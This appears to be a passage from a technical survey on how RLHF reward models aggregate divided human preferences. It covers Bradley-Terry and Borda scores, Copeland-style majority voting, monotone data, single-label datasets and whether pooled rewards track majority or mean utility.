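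Shah and colleagues show that monotone data can be far from every model of the form $F(q_i-q_j)$. For any number of items from four up, they construct monotone win rates whose average squared distance from all such models stays above a fixed constant. In their example, four cars have fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and they rank in the same order for comfort. If one car is at least 10 kilometres per litre more economical, people always choose it. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 then beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4.

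These win rates are monotone, but no single score per car can produce them. The first two rates imply that $q_1-q_2>q_3-q_4$, so $q_1-q_3>q_2-q_4$. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it wins less often.

That example works because economy and comfort rank the cars the same way. If the less economical cars were more comfortable, car 4 would usually beat car 3 and car 3 would usually beat car 2 on comfort, but car 2 would always beat car 4 on economy. Even a single person who chose this way would produce a cycle. So responses can differ in several qualities without causing cycles, as long as the better response tends to be better in all of them. Cycles become a risk when responses trade one quality for another, such as detail for brevity.

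Responses that divide people can break the condition even when everyone's tastes vary symmetrically around a common quality. With normally distributed tastes,

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between their tastes for i and for j. If $s_{ij}$ is the same for every pair, we are back in the safe case. Suppose instead that responses a, b and c have qualities of 1.2, 1 and 0, and that independent tastes have a standard deviation of 3 for a but only 0.5 for b and c. People love or hate a, and mostly agree about the other two. Then a beats b 53 percent of the time and c 65 percent of the time, while b beats c 92 percent of the time. The Borda scores are 1.18 for a and 1.40 for b. The reward ranks b first, although a has both the majority and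 the higher mean utility.

Correlated tastes have the same effect. Someone who likes long answers will tend to like both the paragraph and the full page. That taste cancels when the person compares those two, so $s_{bc}$ is small and b beats c by a wide margin. It still affects comparisons of either one with the two-line answer, so those win rates stay closer to one half. The example of the five voters is roughly like this.

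*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies the correlated probit, a model in which tastes are correlated, and proves that pairwise comparisons can't identify the correlations but choices of the best of three responses can. A developer with many pairwise labels could therefore find that the win rates aren't monotone but couldn't tell from those labels which tastes go together.

Some older evidence suggests that people's choices tend to be monotone. Shah and colleagues cite experiments published between 1959 and 1997 in which models with one score per item fitted poorly, and they quote the most recent as finding that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". None of these experiments concerned language models, whose responses vary in length, tone, content and whether they answer at all. We need annotated datasets to find out whether people's choices between such responses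 also tend to be monotone.

### When some pairs get more comparisons

With monotone data, unequal counts are harmless if they arise only because the sampling model writes some responses more often than others. If both responses in a comparison come independently from a distribution $D$, the reward ranks by the weighted Borda score, and

$$B_D(i)-B_D(j)=\sum_k D(k)\big[P(i\text{ beats }k)-P(j\text{ beats }k)\big]$$

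with each response's win rate against itself again set to one half. No term is negative, whatever $D$ is. The converse holds too. If $D$ puts nearly all of its weight on one response k, then i and j rank by how well they do against k. So a single ranking can agree with the weighted Borda scores for every $D$ only if the data are monotone.

This explains the example in which Shirali and colleagues reversed the ranking of two responses by slightly raising a third one's share of the sample. The reversal could not have happened with monotone data. In the example, the second response narrowly beats the first, but it beats the third only 52 percent of the time, while the first beats the third 57 percent of the time.

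The guarantee no longer holds when the developer chooses which pairs annotators compare. Suppose four responses have the following win rates, which are monotone in the order a, b, c, d, and annotators compare only a with c, c with d, and b with d.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Do annotators compare the pair? | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.55 | No | 0.20 |
| a over c | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 |
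| a over d | 0.95 | No | 0.69 |
| b over c | 0.55 | No | 0.86 |
| b over d | 0.90 | Yes | 0.90 |
| c over d | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 |

The comparisons form a chain, a to c to d to b. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a response with only one opponent gets a score that exactly fits its win rate against that opponent, if each has beaten the other at least once. This applies to a and b, and the only other comparison is between c and d, so the fit reproduces all three recorded win rates. The odds of a over d are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the odds of b over d are 9, so the odds of b over a are 9 / 2.25 = 4. The reward predicts that b beats a 80 percent of the time, but a majority prefers a.

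The developer would see nothing wrong, because the reward fits every comparison in the dataset perfectly. The error comes from multiplying odds along the chain, which is valid under Bradley-Terry but not for all monotone data. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the Borda scores would be 2.1, 1.9, 1.45 and 0.55, in the right order. The frequencies don't have to be equal for a to pass b. Numerically, this happens once annotators compare each of the three missing pairs about 0.4 times as often as each of the others.

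Noothigattu and colleagues give a condition that works for any counts, but it concerns the number of wins rather than the share. If $a$ beat $b$ more times than it lost to $b$, and for every other response $x$, $a$ beat $x$ more times than $b$ did and lost to $x$ fewer times than $b$ did, then the fit never puts $b$ above $a$.

Their proof is a swap. Suppose the best fit did give b the higher score, and exchange the two scores. On the direct comparisons, the higher score now belongs to the response with more wins, so the log-likelihood rises. For each x, the wins over x add

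$$\big[\#(a,x)-\#(b,x)\big]\big[\log F(r_b-r_x)-\log F(r_a-r_x)\big]$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the original scores. Both factors are positive, and the losses to x contribute a similar positive term. The exchange therefore improves a fit that was supposed to be the best one, which is a contradiction. The argument needs only that $F$ is strictly increasing, so it covers the Thurstone model as well as Bradley-Terry. In the chain, a has no recorded wins over d because nobody compared them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

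The swap argument also works for a single pair. If a dominates b in this sense, the reward orders a and b correctly, whatever the rest of the data look like. The paper treats this result as a form of Pareto efficiency, the requirement that the aggregate respect unanimous preferences. If every person values a above b and chooses with some noise, a will dominate b in a large enough pooled dataset with equal counts.

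The same paper contains the original counterexample to pairwise majority consistency. In its data, a beats b three times out of five, a beats c three times out of five, and b beats c ten times out of eleven. Bradley-Terry gives b a reward 0.316 higher than a's. The violation doesn't depend on the unequal counts. With equal counts and the same win rates, the Borda scores are 1.2 for a and 1.31 for b, so b still comes first. Even with equal counts, the data aren't monotone, because a beats b but wins only 60 percent of its comparisons with c, while b wins 91 percent.

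When two batches of data are pooled, unequal counts can also reverse a ranking that each batch gives separately. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c six times out of ten in each of two batches. The first batch adds 101 comparisons in which c nearly always beats b, and the second adds 101 in which b nearly always beats a. Each batch alone ranks a above c. In the pooled data, the near-unanimous results imply that c is better than b and b is better than a. They outweigh the 20 direct comparisons between a and c, so c ranks above a. The combined majorities form a cycle, so no reward can satisfy all of them.

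Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to measure how well a set of comparisons links responses together. When each response has its own free score, connectivity corresponds to a standard quantity from graph theory that is zero if the responses split into two groups with no comparisons between them. By this measure, spreading a fixed number of comparisons over all six pairs connects the four responses about 3.4 times as well as using them only on the chain. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks as connectivity grows. The bound assumes that Bradley-Terry is correct, so it concerns random error, whereas the chain gives the wrong order even with unlimited data. Better coverage of pairs helps with both problems.

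They also measured connectivity in four real preference datasets. They trained a simple reward on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four rewards on responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The reward trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity to the test responses, was 78 percent accurate. The rewards trained on two datasets that emphasise safety and have much lower connectivity were 74 and 75 percent accurate. The reward trained on UltraFeedback, which had less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps between rewards, was the most accurate, at 82 percent. Because the four datasets also differ in subject matter, this comparison can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, so the accuracy doesn't show agreement with a human majority.

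Even with balanced counts, a developer needs enough labels to tell neighbouring responses apart. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest method of all, ranking items by how many comparisons they win. They call it Copeland counting, but other authors use that name for counting the opponents that an item beats by majority. Adding up individual wins estimates the Borda order. With $n$ items and about $m$ comparisons per item, counting recovers the whole order with very high probability if neighbouring items' average win rates differ by at least

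$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}$$

and no method can guarantee the order if the gaps are below about a fiftieth of that. Halving the gap between two responses therefore means collecting four times as many comparisons. The constants leave a wide range. For nine responses whose average win rates are 5 percentage points apart, the theorem guarantees success with about 56,000 comparisons per response and rules out a guarantee only below about 18. One annotator who ranks nine responses supplies eight comparisons for each.

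Shah and Wainwright's guarantee holds for any win rates, because counting wins recovers the Borda order of any population. If the data are also monotone, the Borda order is the same as the majority order, so counting wins or fitting a reward finds what the majority wants.

### Rewards that keep the true order

Work on reward models also uses "monotonic" for a relation between two rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume that each response has a true reward $r$. They argue that the learned reward $\hat r$ only needs to rank responses in the same order as $r$, which means that $\hat r=h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. They call this order consistency.

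The argument holds for some uses. For example, a developer who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will keep the same response under $r$ and $h(r)$. The argument is less complete for training that penalizes moving away from the reference model. In that case, the size of a reward difference matters as well as its sign, so $r$ and $h(r)$ can produce models that behave differently.

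Order consistency helps explain why Bradley-Terry can be useful when its predicted probabilities are wrong. It doesn't explain how a reward can serve people who disagree, because it assumes one true order. Sun and colleagues suppose that annotators choose the truly better response with a probability that depends only on the difference in true reward and grows with it. Such data are always monotone, and the majority order is the true order. This rules out the hard cases, in which response a beats b but b does better than a against c.

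Their formal guarantee is also demanding. It bounds how often the learned order matches the true one, given how often the reward agrees with the annotations. With one reasonable choice of the bound's parameters, a reward that agrees with 99.75 percent of annotations is guaranteed to order at least 75 percent of pairs correctly, minus the percentage of pairs on which annotators are right less than about 97 percent of the time. But when people split 60 to 40 over a pair, no reward can agree with more than 60 percent of the labels on it.

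The paper uses order consistency to justify an even simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it was chosen. With unlimited data and a score for each response that can be set independently, the classifier's best prediction is the share of comparisons the response wins. When every pair is compared equally often, this share is the Borda score divided by the number of opponents, so the classifier ranks responses in the same order as Bradley-Terry and follows the majority under the same condition on the data.

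### Algorithms that respond to added support

A learning algorithm can itself be monotone, in the sense that a response's score rises when support for it grows. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a strong version of this, in which adding a comparison where a beats b never lowers the score of a relative to any other response and never raises the score of b relative to any other response. The result holds for Bradley-Terry, the Thurstone model and any smooth $F$ whose logarithm is concave, as long as each response has its own free score.

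The paper outlines the proof for three responses. With a's score fixed at 0, adding a win for a over b can only lower b's best score. The new comparison doesn't involve c, so it affects c's best score only through b's. A lower score for b lowers the score for c that best fits the comparisons between them, so c's score can't rise either. Relative to both b and c, a's score therefore rises or stays the same. The general proof is much harder because all the other scores change at once.

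The authors wanted these guarantees because researchers were already pooling strangers' judgments to help make serious decisions. In one project, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of kidney patients, and the researchers fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to decide which kinds of patient should get priority. An annotator in such a system can be sure that choosing patient a over patient b won't lower a's score relative to any other patient's.

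But this property doesn't make the reward follow the majority, and it even helps explain why the reward goes against the majority in the paper's counterexample. Suppose b beats c more and more times while c's single win stays fixed. The algorithm correctly raises b's reward relative to a's with each added win. The two are tied when b has four wins over c, and b is ahead after that, although a still beats b three times out of five.

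The guarantee also doesn't stop people from gaining by lying. When two of the five voters claim to prefer c to b, they bring a to the top, even though the comparison doesn't involve a. Under the guarantee, a vote against b lowers it relative to every other response, including a.

Training a language model on a preference for one response over another does not always raise the preferred response's score. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each training step. The chosen response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected one's sometimes rose. The three base models did somewhat better than the three that had already had instruction training, but not consistently.

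This behaviour can't occur when each response's score is free to change independently, but a language model has shared parameters, so a change that affects one response affects others. Suppose the reward is a weight times the number of lines, and a, b and c have 2, 8 and 40 lines. Learning that someone prefers b to c lowers the weight. If the weight falls by 0.01, a's score drops by 0.02, b's by 0.08 and c's by 0.40. So b has gained 0.32 relative to c, but its own score has fallen, and it has lost 0.06 relative to a, which wasn't part of the comparison.

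The gain on the rejected response is the part that survives in general. Bareilles and colleagues prove that if training has reached a strict local minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight $\varepsilon$ moves the score difference between the chosen response y and the rejected response z in the right direction. For Bradley-Terry and DPO, the change is approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\big[1-\sigma(s_y-s_z)\big]\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

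Here $s_y$ and $s_z$ are the two scores, $g$ is the gradient of their difference with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum of the kind they assume, $H$ is positive definite, so the expression is positive whenever $g$ isn't zero. They call this local pairwise monotonicity. In DPO, it means y becomes more likely relative to z, which can happen while both become less likely. For example, if y falls from 10 to 8 percent and z from 10 to 4, y goes from being as likely as z to twice as likely.

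The theorem covers only small changes around a strict minimum, and a model with billions of parameters may never reach one. The result extends to changes of any size if the regularisation is strongly convex and the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Even without a minimum, one sufficiently small training step on a single comparison always raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, unless $g$ is zero. The chosen response's own score also rises in that step if its gradient has a positive inner product with $g$. In the length example the product is negative, because the rejected response's score depends even more strongly on the same weight.

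The paper's sufficient condition for individual scores at the minimum involves a matrix with a row for every possible response. According to the paper, language models are very unlikely to meet this condition, and the theory doesn't account for the observed score changes.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states monotonicity as a requirement on the trained policy. If someone moves a response up in their ranking, the policy must not produce it less often. Reward fitting with free scores and equal counts meets this requirement, because the response's reward rises relative to all the others and the policy's probabilities follow the rewards. The requirement can fail in the length example, because b's reward falls relative to a's. If the policy mostly writes a and b, it will write b less often after someone has voted for it.

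Monotone response therefore can't explain why pooled training would satisfy a majority. Fitting with free scores fully satisfies monotone response, yet the result still goes against the majority, the three people who like brevity. Training a language model guarantees only the pairwise part of the property.

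## One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues explain the success of pooled training by how developers collect labels, and assume nothing about how people's tastes are distributed. Labelling is expensive, so a developer usually shows each pair of responses to only one person. The recorded win rate is then 1 for the response that person chose and 0 for the other, even if the population splits 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues prove that when each pair has only one label, the fitted reward meets both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. This holds even if different people label different pairs and the labels contain cycles.

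### Counting wins

Write $\ell_{ij}=1$ if the annotator who saw i and j chose i, and $\ell_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The proof that the reward ranks responses by Borda score needs only that the two numbers for each pair add up to 1, so it also works with $\ell_{ij}$ in place of $p_{ij}$. The Borda score becomes

$$C_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_{ij}$$

$C_i$ is the number of responses that $i$ beat. In voting theory, the number of opponents a candidate beats by majority is its Copeland score, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) gives the usual version, which adds half a point for each tie. When one person labels each pair, that person's choice is the majority choice, so $C_i$ is the Copeland score of $i$ computed from the labels.

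The rest of the proof only requires counting wins. If one of n responses is a Condorcet winner in the labels, it has n − 1 wins. Every other response lost to it and has at most n − 2 wins, so the winner gets the highest reward. If some ranking agrees with all the labels, the top response has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to zero, so ordering the responses by reward gives exactly that ranking.

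Labels that agree with a ranking are also monotone data, because each response beats every response that a lower-ranked one beats. The reward would therefore follow the ranking even if the sampling model wrote some responses far more often than others. If the labels have a Condorcet winner and the other three responses form a cycle, the winner still comes first, as in the earlier example with four responses, and the other three tie.

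The proof has a gap that is easy to repair. Like the Borda proof, it works only if the loss has a minimum, but the loss has none in the cases the theorem covers. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the exact condition for a unique finite fit, which Ford proved in 1957: a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. A Condorcet winner violates this condition because nothing beats it, so no chain of wins can lead to it.

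The small penalty on large scores from the Borda proof fixes this. Stopping the training early also works. If all scores start equal and follow the gradient in very small steps, the gap between i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(r_i-r_j)}{dt}=(C_i-C_j)-\Big(\sum_{k\neq i,j}\big[\sigma(r_i-r_k)-\sigma(r_j-r_k)\big]+\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big]\Big)$$

The part in large parentheses is zero whenever $r_i=r_j$. So if $i$ has more wins than $j$, $i$'s score moves ahead at once. The two scores can never become equal again, so the developer gets the right order no matter when training stops.

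### A majority vote before fitting

When several people label each pair, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses the share of annotators who preferred each item and returns the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues propose a small change, which they call Copeland RLHF. For each pair, they set $\ell_{ij}=1$ if more than half of the annotators preferred i and $\ell_{ij}=0$ otherwise, then fit Bradley-Terry to these labels. An odd number of annotators avoids ties. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments already reduce divided labels to the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise.

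With this change, the reward ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. If the annotators all rank the same responses, this ranking meets four requirements: majority consistency, Condorcet consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality, which requires i to rank above j if everyone prefers i to j. The counting argument covers the first three, since a response that more than half of the annotators put first is also a Condorcet winner. For Pareto optimality, suppose everyone prefers i to j. Anyone who prefers j to some k also prefers i to k, so i beats everything that j beats. Since i also beats j, it has at least one more win than j.

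The five voters' majority verdicts give Copeland scores of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The reward now ranks the responses a, b, c, as the majority does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings, with colours instead of responses, and finds it counterintuitive that Borda puts b first.

The vote may make things worse by the other two standards. Switching the policy from b to a lowers mean utility under the first set of values given for these voters but raises it under the second. The switch also lowers the win rate against a model that writes all three responses equally often. However, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves a limit on how much mean utility the Copeland rule can lose when individuals choose with a particular kind of noise, and the limit doesn't grow with the number of responses.

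The vote causes these losses by discarding margins. All five voters prefer b to c and only three prefer a to b, but the vote records both results as 1. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, the fitted rewards for a, b and c are 1.76, 0 and −1.76, which predict an 85 percent win rate in both comparisons. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) calls discarding margins the Copeland rule's key drawback and adds a threshold. A response earns a full point only if its win rate exceeds one half by more than the threshold, and closer results count as ties. With a threshold of 0.1, both of a's wins become ties. The scores are then 1 for a, 1.5 for b and 0.5 for c, so b ranks first again.

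### From the labels to the population

The theorem for single labels guarantees that the reward agrees with the recorded labels, but most people who use the model didn't supply those labels. Suppose 55 percent of a population prefers a to b, 55 percent prefers a to c, and a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair. Then a wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. About 70 percent of the time, the population's Condorcet winner isn't the Condorcet winner in the labels, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. With eight such opponents instead of two, a wins every comparison less than 1 percent of the time.

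For the five voters, b always beats c, so only three kinds of result are possible. Response a wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, and b wins both of its own 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle and the three rewards are equal. So a, which most of the voters put first, is less likely than b to get the top reward.

The expected number of wins explains why. The label $\ell_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $p_{ij}$, so

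$$\mathbb{E}[C_i]=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}=B_i$$

The win counts average 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 over all the datasets the developer might have collected, and these averages are the population's Borda scores. Single labels therefore give the same Borda scores as before with sampling noise added, and *a* can come first only because of that noise.

The noise matters less as the number of responses grows. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee that counting wins recovers the population's Borda order also covers one label per pair. Suppose the five voters' population judges a, b and twenty different full-page answers that people regard just as they regard c. With one independent label per pair, b gets more wins than a over 99.9 percent of the time, and a wins all 21 of its comparisons in about one in 46,000 datasets. Such a collection is plausible because the responses sampled for a prompt often include many near-duplicates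 of one answer, as Halpern and colleagues note.

The labels aren't independent if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's annotators did. The reward then follows that person's ranking. For the five voters, a comes first 60 percent of the time and b 40 percent. This is better for the majority than independent labels, but the reward still depends on who happened to be given the prompt.

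Several labels per pair make the majority vote more reliable, but a 60–40 split requires many labels. If each label comes from a randomly chosen person, the chances for the five voters' population are as follows.

| Labels per pair, with a majority vote | a first | b first | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 7 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

Without the vote, a's chance approaches zero as labels are added, because the shares settle at their population values and the fit returns the Borda order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found a similar contrast in a simulation with a 60–40 population and rewards that were weighted sums of features. A rule based on Copeland scores no longer violated pairwise majority consistency once it had 100 comparisons per pair. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting violated it more often as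 comparisons were added, eventually in every run.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between standard training and the Copeland rule "largely incidental", a result of the costs that restrict each comparison to one annotator, and they warn developers who may collect several labels per comparison in future. They also say that their majority vote would need significantly more annotators and data. The vote changes nothing on the datasets they have in mind, because each comparison has only one label.

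So the theorem explains agreement with a population only when one person's choice predicts everyone else's well. If 95 percent of people prefer a to b and 95 percent prefer a to c, independent single labels show a as the Condorcet winner about 90 percent of the time. But people in that population seldom disagree, so this case doesn't explain why training works when people do.

### Missing pairs and shared scores

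The proof also requires a label for every pair. Suppose a would beat b, c and d if anyone compared them, but the developer has labels only for a against d, b against c, and b against d. Response a wins its one comparison, and b wins both of its comparisons. With a small penalty on large scores, the fit ranks b above a, even though every label is correct. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats it as a key limitation of RLHF that the reward depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. If a prompt has just two responses, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen one gets a higher reward than the rejected one.

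The last condition is that every response has its own free score. A reward model shares weights across prompts, so it can't easily fit each label separately. Suppose a thousand prompts ask nearly the same question, each with a short answer and a paragraph, and one person labels each pair. If the reward model can't distinguish the prompts, the effect is the same as if a thousand people had labelled a single pair, with about 600 choosing the short answer and 400 the paragraph. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* states more generally that a reward can at best match the average win rate over all the pairs that its features don't distinguish. The more the model generalises in this way, the less it matters that each pair had only one label.

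Even with labels from one perfectly consistent person, the fitted reward may get that person's preferences wrong if it can't score each response independently. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with a single voter, three responses, and a reward that is a weighted sum of two features, where the overall size of the weights is fixed. The best fit reverses one of the voter's three preferences, because two of the responses are so similar that ordering them correctly barely lowers the loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way of computing the reward that meets all four requirements for rewards of this kind.

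### Matching the shares of groups

Even if the reward matched every majority preference, a model that always wrote the winning response would never write the one the minority prefers. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest judging a model by how often it writes each response. If three people prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, they consider it fairer for the model to write a 60 percent of the time and b 40 percent than to always write a.

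For more than two responses, their basic requirement, preference matching, asks for probabilities $p_i$ that reproduce every win rate:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}$$

Such probabilities exist exactly when the population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the reward then recovers them, since $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i}$, but the usual final training step distorts them. For the 60–40 split, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that writes both responses equally often, the trained model writes response $a$ 98 percent of the time. To preserve the probabilities, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model with a bonus for varied output (the entropy of the policy, with a weight of one).

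When the population doesn't obey Bradley-Terry, they divide it into groups that do, find the matching probabilities for each group, and average them in proportion to group size:

$$p^*=\sum_k\frac{|U_k|}{|U|}\,p^*_k$$

Here $U$ is the set of all annotators and $U_k$ is the k-th group. This requirement is called group preference matching. A suitable division always exists, because each person can be their own group. Someone with a fixed ranking is the limiting case of a Bradley-Terry chooser who makes fewer and fewer errors, so all of that person's probability goes to their favourite response. If everyone has a fixed ranking, the target probability for each response is the share of people who rank it first.

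For the five voters, the target is 60 percent for a, 40 percent for b and 0 percent for c. The fitted rewards, converted to probabilities in proportion to $e^{r_i}$, give 38, 51 and 11 percent. No later adjustment could fix this for every population, because populations with different targets can get the same rewards. In the group of five introduced earlier, two people rank the responses a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > b > a. This group gets the same rewards as the five voters, but its target is 40, 40 and 20 percent.

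The complete comparison matrix wouldn't be enough either. If half of people rank three responses a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every win rate is 50 percent. The same is true if half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. But the target splits the probability between a and c in the first case and between b and c in the second. A developer would have to ask people for their favourite or keep track of who gave which answer.

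Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating $p^*_i$ as the share of annotators who rank i first, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to $p^*_i/(p^*_i+p^*_j)$ instead of the win rate of i over j. The fit is exact because these ratios already have the Bradley-Terry form.

The target also depends on how the population is divided, although they claim it doesn't. Suppose half the people rank the responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. As one group they obey Bradley-Terry, with every win rate at 50 percent, so each response should get a third of the probability. If each person is a separate group, a and c get half each and b gets nothing. The proof wrongly assumes that a group's matching probabilities are the average of its members'. The requirement therefore isn't well defined until someone decides what counts as a group. In this example, that choice determines whether the model ever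 writes b, which everyone ranks second.

Treating each person as a group settles the question, but then only each person's first choice matters. For the five voters, the resulting policy has a mean utility of about 0.74 under both of the earlier sets of values. Always writing b would achieve 0.94 under the first set, and always writing a would achieve 0.92 under the second.

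## When the learned reward follows average utility

A majority vote counts how many people prefer each option, while mean utility also depends on how much each person gains or loses. The five voters' rankings fit both of the earlier sets of values, but b has the higher mean utility in the first set and a has the higher mean utility in the second. A method that uses only the rankings must give the same answer for both sets, so it is wrong for at least one. The pooled reward puts b first, which is wrong for the second set.

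The pooled reward would follow average utility if everyone's values were evenly spaced on a common scale, with 1 for a person's favourite, 0.5 for the second choice and 0 for the last. The mean utilities would then be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, exactly half the Borda scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that a response's Borda score is, up to scale, its average percentile across people when each person ranks all the responses by value. Mean utility averages the values themselves. If most of a person's values lie near the middle and a few are extreme, percentiles compress the extremes. The pooled reward therefore gives too little weight to the students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant. The same compression limits the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous preferences.

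Shirali and colleagues give a reason to aim for the mean. A person's choices reveal only differences in value, so adding 10 to all of one person's values changes none of their choices. A rule for combining people's values should rank the options the same way after such an addition, and under mild conditions only weighted sums do. This excludes, for example, maximising the value of the worst-off person. Equal weights give the mean. But adding people's values requires a common unit, and under Bradley-Terry each person's unit is set by the noise in their own choices, so a careful annotator will seem to care more than a careless one who feels the same way.

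### What anonymous comparisons can't show

Suppose everyone values response a at 0. In one population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer a and half prefer b. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses correctly by mean utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

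Nobody in that example makes errors. If people instead choose according to Bradley-Terry, each person's consistency reflects how strongly they feel, but pooling everyone's comparisons loses this information. Suppose a beats b in 60 percent of comparisons. If everyone chooses a 60 percent of the time, people value a more than b by 0.41 on average. But if two-thirds of people choose a 89.5 percent of the time and the rest choose it 1 percent of the time, the win rate is still 60 percent, and b has the higher mean utility, by 0.10.

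Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the difference in utility. In one proof, they take any population, keep a representative fraction $1/\gamma$ of it, multiply those people's utilities by $\gamma$, and replace everyone else with people who are indifferent to everything. The mean utilities don't change, but every win rate is now within $1/(2\gamma)$ of one half. With $\gamma=100$, every win rate lies between 49.5 and 50.5 percent. Increasing $\gamma$ brings the labels as close to coin flips as we like, whatever the true order, so no number of comparisons chosen from the mean utilities alone can guarantee a better result than guessing.

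*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even one person's error-free rankings can be insufficient. Its analysis treats users' questions as voters and the ways of answering that a model learned in pretraining as candidates. The model can't predict which way suits each question, so it has to use the same one for many questions. Suppose a direct style is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, a careful style is worth 0.9 on each, and a third style is worth 0, 0 and 1. The careful style has the highest total, 2.7, compared with 2 for the direct style and 1 for the third. But it always ranks second, so it gets three Borda points to the direct style's four, and the pooled reward favours the direct style.

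They suspect that this happens to backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator for pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, and it usually chose the answer without backtracking. Because both answers were correct, the test measures only a preference for shorter reasoning and doesn't show that training on such labels would reduce accuracy.

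Zhao and colleagues prove that, when there are far more questions than ways of answering, for any pretrained model and training algorithm there is some objective for which even unlimited error-free comparisons leave the trained model well short of the best it could have been. Noise in the labels may not help. If the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their values, then values of 1 and 0.5 produce the same choice probabilities as 0.1 and 0.05, so the labels don't show how large the difference in value is. The Bradley-Terry model used for rewards avoids this particular problem because it depends on differences in value, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise tracks strength of preference reliably enough in practice. They recommend also collecting some numerical ratings, and cite a voting rule that needs only about $(\log m)^2$ of them for $m$ options to limit the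 worst-case loss to a constant factor.

### When people disagree only slightly

These results allow any population at all. For populations that disagree only a little, the pooled reward comes close to mean utility. Let $\Delta$ be how much more a randomly chosen person values a than b, with mean $\bar\Delta$ and variance $V$ across the population, and suppose each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry. The win rate is the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues expand $\sigma$ around $\bar\Delta$. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

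$$P(a\text{ beats }b)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

The first term is the win rate that Bradley-Terry predicts from the mean utilities, and the second is the effect of disagreement. Since $\sigma''=-2\sigma(1-\sigma)(\sigma-\tfrac12)$, we can also write

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)-\tfrac12\approx\big(\sigma(\bar\Delta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big(1-V\,\sigma(\bar\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\bar\Delta)\big]\Big)$$

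Disagreement moves the better response's win rate closer to one half. If $\bar\Delta=1$ and everyone agrees, a wins 73.1 percent of the time. If $V=0.25$, it wins about 72.0 percent, and fitting Bradley-Terry to that rate gives a gap of 0.94 instead of 1. The approximation is poor when $V$ is large. For normally distributed values with $V=4$, it gives a win rate of 54.9 percent, but the true rate is 64.8 percent.

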